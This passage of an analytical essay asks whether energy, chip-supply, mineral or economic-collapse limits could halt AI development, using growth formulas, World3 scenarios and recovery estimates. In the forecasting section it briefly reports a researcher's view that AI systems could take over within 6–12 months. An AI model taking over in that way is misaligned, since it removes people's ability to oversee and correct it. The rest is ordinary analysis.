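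It reaches a similar conclusion about chips. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but manufacturers could plausibly supply enough chips by 2030 for a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's. At the current growth rate, a run would be only 10,000 times larger by then. Bengio and colleagues are less sure about investment. If AI doesn't earn enough revenue, companies may stop paying for larger runs well before they run out of chips or power.

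This seems about right, though the report acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether factories and power stations can keep up with demand. The IEA's figures suggest that bottlenecks are already delaying AI somewhat. Investment by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise another 75% in 2026, but the IEA barely raised its forecast for 2030 because equipment was arriving too slowly.

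In any case, the largest training runs can't keep growing at their current rate much beyond 2030 unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used in these runs is growing 5-fold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold. The share of the world's AI chips that the largest run needs therefore doubles each year. If that share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

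### Why growth must stop eventually

Any constant percentage growth in energy use reaches any fixed limit surprisingly fast. If a supply is M times present use and use grows by a fraction g each year, the supply lasts

t = ln M / ln(1 + g)

years. Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times the 20 TW that people use. The table applies the formula to all human energy use, to data centres at the 14% a year implied by the IEA's forecast for 2030, and to AI hardware if it kept doubling every year.

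| What grows | Growth a year | Years to reach 20 TW | Years to reach 120,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 3% | already there | 290 |
| All human energy use | 15% | already there | 62 |
| Data centres, from 55 GW | 14% | 44 | 108 |
| AI hardware, from 30 GW | 100% | 9 | 22 |

The exact size of the limit hardly affects when rapid growth would reach it. If people could use only a tenth of the sunlight, growth at 15% a year would reach the limit about 16 years sooner. The practical limit is lower still. Solar panels on 1% of the world's land could supply 60 TW, and energy use growing at 3% a year would pass that in only 37 years.

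Better chips can postpone the limit but not remove it. If engineers closed the whole gap between the Grok 4 data centre and Landauer's minimum, AI could do 800,000 times as much computing with the same power. If the computing used in training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would use up that gain in a little over eight years. Better algorithms could also get more out of each computation, but nobody knows how much more.

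None of this prevents AI from being developed. An AI industry that reached the limit could keep running at that size, and a civilization that could no longer expand its energy supply could still train very large models with a small part of that supply. AI could also grow enormously before reaching the limit, since even the 60 TW from 1% of the land is 2,000 times the power capacity of all the AI hardware in use at the end of 2025.

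Waste heat would become a problem before sunlight ran out. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and Earth can lose more heat to space only by getting warmer. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere initially traps about 1,900 TW and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C. Releasing 1,900 TW of heat from nuclear fission or fusion would warm it by roughly as much. Energy use would reach that level, 95 times today's, in about 150 years if it grew by 3% a year, or in about 33 years if it grew by 15%.

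Solar power adds less heat, because the sunlight would mostly have turned into heat anyway. But pale desert reflects about a third of the light that falls on it and a dark panel only about a tenth, so a panel there that yields 40 watts per square metre also increases the sunlight absorbed by nearly 50 watts per square metre. Panels on dark ground add much less.

Companies could avoid both limits for a while by putting solar panels and computers in space. The equipment would still have to get rid of its heat, but that heat wouldn't warm the Earth. But if human energy use grew by 15% a year from today's level, it would reach the sun's total output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, in about 220 years.

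## Whether scarcity could break the chip industry

Even if every material stays available, AI needs an industry that can turn those materials into chips. Chipmaking requires almost perfectly pure materials, uninterrupted power, thousands of specialised suppliers and enough customers to pay for very expensive factories. Scarcity could hinder AI development indirectly, by shrinking the economy that supports this industry or by contributing to a collapse after which survivors couldn't rebuild the industry. A slow economic decline would probably delay AI rather than stop it. A collapse could stop AI for centuries, but scarcity alone is unlikely to cause one.

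### Purity, power and suppliers

Chipmakers start with silicon that contains less than about one foreign atom per billion. They build the circuits in more than a thousand steps over roughly three months, and a fault at any step can ruin all the earlier work. In early 2019 TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, used a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that defines the circuit patterns. The damaged wafers cost TSMC about $550 million in sales that quarter. A few months later, Western Digital lost about 6 billion gigabytes of flash memory because of a 13-minute power cut at a Japanese factory.

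A chip factory can protect itself from an unreliable grid with batteries and generators, so poor power mostly just raises its costs. Losing a supplier is harder to plan for. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, explains why long supply chains can be less reliable than any of their members. If a product needs N suppliers and supplier i fails with probability Fᵢ, the chance that at least one fails is

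1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

Suppose a chip factory needs 1,000 inputs, each from a single supplier with an independent 0.1% chance of a long shutdown in a given year. The chance of losing at least one input is 63% a year. If every input had two such suppliers, the chance of losing both suppliers of at least one input would be 0.1%.

Real suppliers are often less independent than they look. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut. Manheim cites research on several industries in which 12–13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same supplier themselves. If 120 of the 1,000 pairs in the example each had their own shared supplier with a 0.1% chance of failing, the annual risk would rise from 0.1% to 11%.

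Manheim argues that companies will invest too little in resilience, because a company that fails loses at most its own value while its customers bear the rest of the damage. Moderate precautions can make matters worse, because when failures are rare, people build ever more complicated systems before one occurs. By then they may be unable to return to simpler systems, because they have scrapped the old production lines and the workers who knew the old methods have left.

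This is a plausible account of how a chip shortage could spread, but Manheim offers it as a hypothesis and gives no data on chipmaking. The formula also counts any failure as a failure of the whole system. In practice, factories hold stocks, and customers can redirect scarce supplies to the most valuable uses, as chipmakers did during the helium shortage of 2026.

### The cost of a smaller market

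An advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion. If it makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, that comes to about $6,700 a wafer before materials and wages. If demand fell by 90%, the cost would rise to $67,000 a wafer.

Makers of AI chips might survive a tenfold rise in production costs, though makers of cheap chips could not. A wafer holds about 60 large AI processors, so the factory's cost per processor would rise from about $110 to $1,100, while the finished cards sell for tens of thousands of dollars. AI chips would therefore be among the last products to become unaffordable as the market shrank.

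But the calculation covers only one factory. Makers of lenses, gases and testing equipment also have fixed costs, and many of them sell to the whole chip industry. If phone and car makers stopped buying chips, AI companies would have to cover most of these suppliers' fixed costs themselves or accept older technology.

The chip industry has survived one severe contraction. Although sales fell by 32% in 2001, after the dot-com boom ended, manufacturers still introduced smaller transistors on roughly the usual schedule. But investors expected demand to recover, as it soon did. Nobody knows how many would keep funding factories if they expected demand to fall for decades.

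### Making simpler chips

People can make very simple chips with little equipment. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made an array of 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, with features about as large as those of Intel's first microprocessor from 1971. A Japanese project called Minimal Fab has built small machines that process wafers about the size of a fingernail without a large clean room. But Zeloof bought his pure silicon and chemicals from the existing industry, and his array had far fewer transistors than an A100, which has 54 billion.

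The effect on AI would therefore depend on how far chipmaking fell back. The table gives estimates of how long 100,000 chips of each generation would take to train a model like GPT-4, which needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. These estimates assume that the chips average 30% of their maximum speed.

| Chip | Smallest features (nominal) | Operations per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium (1993) | 800 nanometres | about 10⁸ | 210,000 years |
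| Nvidia Titan X (2015) | 28 nanometres | 6 × 10¹² | 3.5 years |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nanometres | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 25 days |

The middle row is somewhat optimistic, because the Titan X had little memory and slow connections to other cards. Even so, losing a decade of progress in chipmaking would have made GPT-4 slow and expensive, but not impossible. TSMC made the A100 without extreme-ultraviolet machines, so losing those machines, ASML's most advanced product, would set the industry back by less than a decade. With 1993 technology, GPT-4 would be far out of reach, though small image-recognition programs would still be possible.

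### How long existing chips would last

If factories stopped making AI chips, the existing ones would fail gradually. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in the cards or their memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100 cards 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the cards would fail in a year if each interruption meant a lost card. The table compares this with a more pessimistic assumption, based on the shorter lifespans described earlier, that half the cards fail every three years.

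| Years after production stops | Left if 9% fail each year | Left if half fail every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 31% |
| 10 | 39% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 1% |

Operators could slow the losses by running the cards cooler and reusing parts from broken ones. But equipment usually fails more often as it ages, and fans and power supplies wear out too. Owners would also have to keep copying their trained models, because flash drives can lose data after some years without power.

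A tenth of the AI hardware in use at the end of 2025 would draw about 3 gigawatts, and in a little over four days it could use as much electricity as training Grok 4 did. So even on the more pessimistic assumption, people could still train large models ten years after production stopped, provided they had power, working networks and engineers. An interruption of a few years would slow AI's growth without ending it, but one lasting several decades would leave almost no working hardware.

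### How World3 produces decline

*The great energy descent* challenges the idea that the future will be an "extended present" in which industrial growth continues. The best-known model of how that growth could end is World3, the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*. It follows population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Each affects the others, often after a delay. For example, more factories produce more goods and investment, but also use up resources and pollute farmland.

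World3 combines all fuels and minerals into a single stock. As the stock shrinks, industry has to devote more of its capital (machines and buildings) to obtaining what remains, which leaves less capital for making everything else, including replacement machines. In the 1972 version, three dollars of capital yield one dollar of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years. If f is the share of capital used to obtain resources and s is the share of output invested in new industrial capital, then capital grows each year by

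s(1 − f)/3 − 1/14

The next table assumes an s of 30% and takes the values of f from the model.

| Share of the resource left | Capital needed to obtain it (f) | Annual growth of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 10% | +1.9% |
| 40% | 20% | +0.9% |
| 30% | 50% | −2.1% |
| 20% | 70% | −4.1% |

The modelled economy switches from growth to decline when about 37% of the resource is left. It declines because it can no longer both extract resources and replace worn-out machines, not because it runs out of material. A fall in energy return on investment (EROI) has a similar effect, leaving less energy for other uses.

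The result depends on the assumptions. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, describe the four scenarios that later researchers have compared most often:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | historical trends continue | resource depletion causes collapse |
| Business as usual 2 | twice as many resources | pollution causes collapse |
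| Comprehensive technology | the extra resources and very rapid technical progress | the cost of technology reduces output, but without a collapse |
| Stabilized world | the same technology and a deliberate end to growth | population and living standards stabilize |

### Comparing World3 with data

In 2008 Graham Turner compared World3 with data for 1970–2000 and found that the world had stayed closest to the business as usual scenario. Pasqualino and colleagues (2015) found more differences, with services growing faster than in the model and food production rising with less damage to the land. Gaya Herrington (2021) used data up to 2020 and found that the business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology scenarios fitted best and the stabilized world scenario fitted worst.

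These comparisons show that World3 reproduced several decades of growth fairly well, which is impressive for a model from 1972. They are much weaker evidence of a coming collapse. The scenarios resemble each other before their turning points, so we can't use data from the years of growth to determine which turning point is correct. Only one of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios includes a collapse.

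Nebel and colleagues (2024) adjusted 35 of the model's variables to fit eight sets of data. The resulting scenario lay between the two business-as-usual scenarios, and resource depletion still caused a collapse. Guliyeva and colleagues report that this collapse came fifty years later than in the original. That figure is probably an error, because Nebel and colleagues described a decline beginning in the coming decade, with most peaks only a few years later than before.

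Critics have objected to World3's treatment of technology and substitution from the start. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1973 that it lacked empirical support, and in 1992 that it neglected innovation and the economy's response to scarcity. H. S. D. Cole objected that small changes to a few numbers could turn collapse into growth. Jay Forrester, whose earlier work was the basis for World3, replied that the model was for exploring how policies and feedbacks interact, not for predicting dates. He also accused Nordhaus of comparing quantities that were not comparable.

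Guliyeva and colleagues think later evidence has largely overturned the early criticism of World3. That seems too generous to the model on substitution. A good fit to past growth does not show how easily people will replace scarce resources later. World3 has no renewable substitute for fuel, and it can't represent a switch from copper to aluminium because both belong to the same stock. It includes substitution only through assumptions about how much resource there is and how efficiently people use it. Critics such as Nordhaus have not shown that substitution will always come quickly enough either, and a model with one combined resource can't settle that question.

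### Adding computing to the model

Guliyeva and colleagues also tried to add AI to World3. They planned a separate AI sector, but it needed too much data, so they instead assigned a share of industrial output to AI and estimated the pollution from its electricity use and electronic waste. Compared with business as usual, the model's stock of long-lived pollution peaked 4% higher and was 45% higher in 2100, when humanity's ecological footprint was about 11% larger.

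The paper presents its model as a proof of concept, since the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. The model gives almost no information about whether scarcity could stop AI. It adds AI as a source of pollution, so pollution rises, but the equations for resource depletion, output and productivity stay the same. AI's pollution also depends on industrial output, so the model assumes that an industrial decline reduces AI.

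The paper suggests a more relevant experiment in which regulation or raw material shortages hold back AI, but the researchers did not run it. A useful version would also have to let AI affect productivity, because AI could postpone the decline that threatens it by improving mining or solar panels.

### Depletion dates and AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human research team without AI. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

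Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. They also extrapolated several trends, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4%. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously but not to trust any exact date.

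Other forecasters have also changed their AI timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

The table compares these forecasts with the estimates for energy and materials.

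| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 |
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Superintelligence (Patel) | by 2030 |
| Industrial decline begins in World3's collapse scenarios | 2020s to 2030s |
| Copper resources run out if mining grows by 2% a year | 2110 |
| Known uranium runs out at the present rate of use | 2140s |
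| Identified helium resources run out at the 2025 rate | 2230s |

If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right, minerals will run out far too late to prevent these advances. If the advances came fifty years later than the 2027 forecast, they would still come before copper is projected to run out. World3 is the exception, because the decline it projects could begin within a few years of the dates forecast for AI.

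But a gradual economic decline would take time to have much effect. If world economic output fell by 4% a year for ten years, it would end up about a third lower. The largest technology companies are on course to invest about $700 billion in 2026, or roughly 0.6% of world output. Investing the same amount after such a decline would take about 0.9% of output.

Continuing would therefore take few physical resources. The larger danger is that investors would expect lower profits or governments would give food and heating priority over data centres. Either could delay AI by years, and a permanently smaller economy could limit the scale of AI. A decline could prevent a given level of AI altogether only if it began early enough and continued until developers could no longer afford to try.

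### Whether ruins are better than ore

A sudden collapse could do more lasting damage. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom uses "crunch" to describe an outcome in which humanity survives but never develops much further. One of his examples is a society that can't rebuild because it lacks accessible coal, oil and minerals. He says surviving information about our technology could make recovery easier, and he thinks a crunch is much less likely than extinction.

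A 2009 dispute on LessWrong about this possibility began with *Why safety is not safe*, a post by rwallace. The post opens with a story set in 3009, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart and wonders why an earlier civilization disappeared. People say that its horseless carriages drank "the black blood of the earth", which ran out long ago. But the post is mainly about technological stagnation, and its main historical example is China's ocean-going fleets, which disappeared by the sixteenth century for political reasons.

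One commenter claimed that present trends, extended in a straight line, lead to a "horse-and-cart world". Another thought depletion would cause only temporary hardship. The argument then turned to whether survivors could find enough metal. The pessimists said that earlier generations had taken the ores near the surface and that people without modern machinery could not reach the rest. An optimist replied that people could reuse copper and iron, and that the wreckage of an industrial civilization would be better ore than any natural deposit.

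A third commenter objected that used metal is too scattered and worn to gather efficiently. The commenter argued that geology helps people find ore, but people lose track of where metal is once it has been used, and that companies would already be mining landfills if scrap were better than ore. Another participant replied that people already recycle most large pieces of metal, such as those in buildings and vehicles, and that many of these would survive a collapse.

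The optimists have the better case for common metals. Copper wire is more than 99% copper, while typical ore is about 0.5%. Survivors could also find cities and railways much more easily than buried ores. Landfills are a poor comparison because recyclers have already removed the most valuable scrap.

Survivors would also have a large amount of metal. Roughly 450 million tonnes of copper are in use today. If a disaster killed 99% of people and left the copper, each of the 80 million survivors would have more than five tonnes. Bronze Age people could melt copper, and a blacksmith can reshape steel without melting it. Even rust, if it stays in one place, contains about as much iron as a rich ore.

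The pessimists are closer to the truth about scarce metals. Survivors with simple furnaces could not recover the gallium or tantalum in electronics. But they would have no use for either metal until they had rebuilt most of an industrial economy, and by then they could mine or separate small amounts. Until then, they would benefit most from keeping old chips working.

### Rebuilding industry without coal

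Ruins can supply metal but not the coal and oil that people have burned. In an essay partly reproduced in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Lewis Dartnell asked how a society without cheap coal would ever develop a steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into useful work, so it was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Dartnell doubted that engineers could have built internal combustion engines without first learning on simpler steam engines.

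This difficulty would be smaller the second time, because survivors with a physics textbook or a broken motor would not need to repeat three centuries of experiments. They could start with water turbines and generators, which are simpler to make than solar panels and need no fuel. Dartnell's question applies much more to a society that had lost the knowledge as well as the coal.

Industrial heat is harder to replace. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* quotes Dartnell's explanation that mirrors can concentrate sunlight but would have difficulty reaching the temperatures of an iron-smelting blast furnace. He concludes that modern industry has to burn something, though not necessarily a fossil fuel. *Irrecoverable collapse* mentions a secondhand suggestion that charcoal might replace coal, but leaves open whether this is feasible.

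A rough calculation suggests charcoal could replace coal for some uses but not all. In 1850 Britain mined about 60 million tonnes of coal. Replacing its energy would have taken around 90 million tonnes of dry wood a year. If a managed forest yields 5 tonnes per hectare each year, that would have required about 180,000 square kilometres, more than three-quarters of the area of Great Britain. The iron industry alone would have needed closer to a tenth of the island.

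A world with few people would have much more wood per person. The world's forests cover about 4 billion hectares, or 50 hectares for each of 80 million survivors. Even a harvest of one tonne per hectare a year would provide about 25 kilowatts per person, eleven times today's average energy use. With one billion people, the same harvest would provide only 2 kilowatts each. Much of the forest would be too remote to use, but fuel would become scarce only after a good deal of recovery.

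A second industrial revolution might not lack coal either. Britain mined only about 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, while known reserves worldwide still exceed a trillion tonnes. Much of that is too deep to mine with hand tools, but some lies in thick seams near the surface. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his book *What We Owe the Future* that easily accessible fossil fuels may be crucial for recovery. On Twitter, MacAskill (2022) summarized Dartnell's conclusion as saying that industrializing again without fossil fuels would be difficult. That is a reason to leave some accessible coal in the ground, but it doesn't imply that industrializing without it would be impossible.

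In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considered resources together with knowledge, institutions and population. She also allowed for a "demonstration effect", since survivors would know that an industrial economy was possible. She concluded that they could industrialize again but might take much longer than the first time. The post is now labelled "outdated research", and its conclusion is hard to test against history because the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about how much cheap coal mattered.

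### Rebuilding the chip industry

Survivors who recovered electricity and steel would still be far from making AI chips. No country today makes the most advanced chips without foreign equipment or materials, which suggests that making them requires a very large population of specialists and customers. A population of 80 million survivors would take about 250 years to reach one billion if it grew by 1% a year, or nearly 130 years if it grew by 2%.

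A recovering population might not need to grow to a billion people to make useful computers. The United States had about 200 million when Intel produced its first microprocessor, though it also traded with other industrial countries. Better knowledge could reduce the number further. But surviving chips would have failed long before most of this growth happened, so people would have to build their first new computers without much help from old ones.

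A comment on *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares resources to apples on a tree. If people have already eaten the low-hanging apples, survivors of a collapse will find it harder to rebuild the tall ladders, but they will be fine once they have rebuilt them. By this reasoning, depletion would mainly delay AI after a collapse, because a society able to make advanced chips again could also mine poor ores and build solar panels.

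### War, scarcity and delay

One participant in the 2009 dispute, Roko, described how depletion might lead to a collapse. Fossil fuel shortages would push countries into conflict, leading to a nuclear war in 2050, then famine and medieval societies by about 2075. Roko still thought it more likely than not that technological civilization would rise again.

In that story, war and famine do most of the damage, and scarcity matters before and after them. It helps to start the war, and it makes the recovery harder. The same separation is useful for other scenarios:

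| Scenario | Likely effect on AI | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of a critical metal or gas stop | delay of months or years | politics or war |
| War destroys Taiwan's chip factories | delay of years | war |
| Resource costs rise for decades, as in World3 | delay, and possibly a cap | scarcity |
| Nuclear war causes a global collapse | delay of centuries, possibly prevention | war, with scarcity slowing recovery |

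Another participant thought Roko's chain of events very unlikely. This participant saw less than a 1% chance that scarcity would halve income per person in many wealthy countries within fifty years and, if that happened, less than a 5% chance of a large nuclear war between major powers. The combined chance is less than 0.05%. Both admitted they had no good way to assign such probabilities.

The 0.05% figure also leaves out wars that follow much milder shortages. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil because of an existing war in Asia, and within a few months Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The world had plenty of oil at the time, but Japan couldn't buy enough of it. Scarcity could make a war more likely long before it halved anyone's income, although rivalry between countries would still be a large part of the cause.

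The worry khafra raised in 2010, that another catastrophe could strike during a long delay, also applies to recovery. Suppose survivors need 500 years to rebuild the chip industry and face a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that ends the attempt for good. They would have a 39% chance of never finishing. At an annual risk of 0.01%, that chance falls to 5%.
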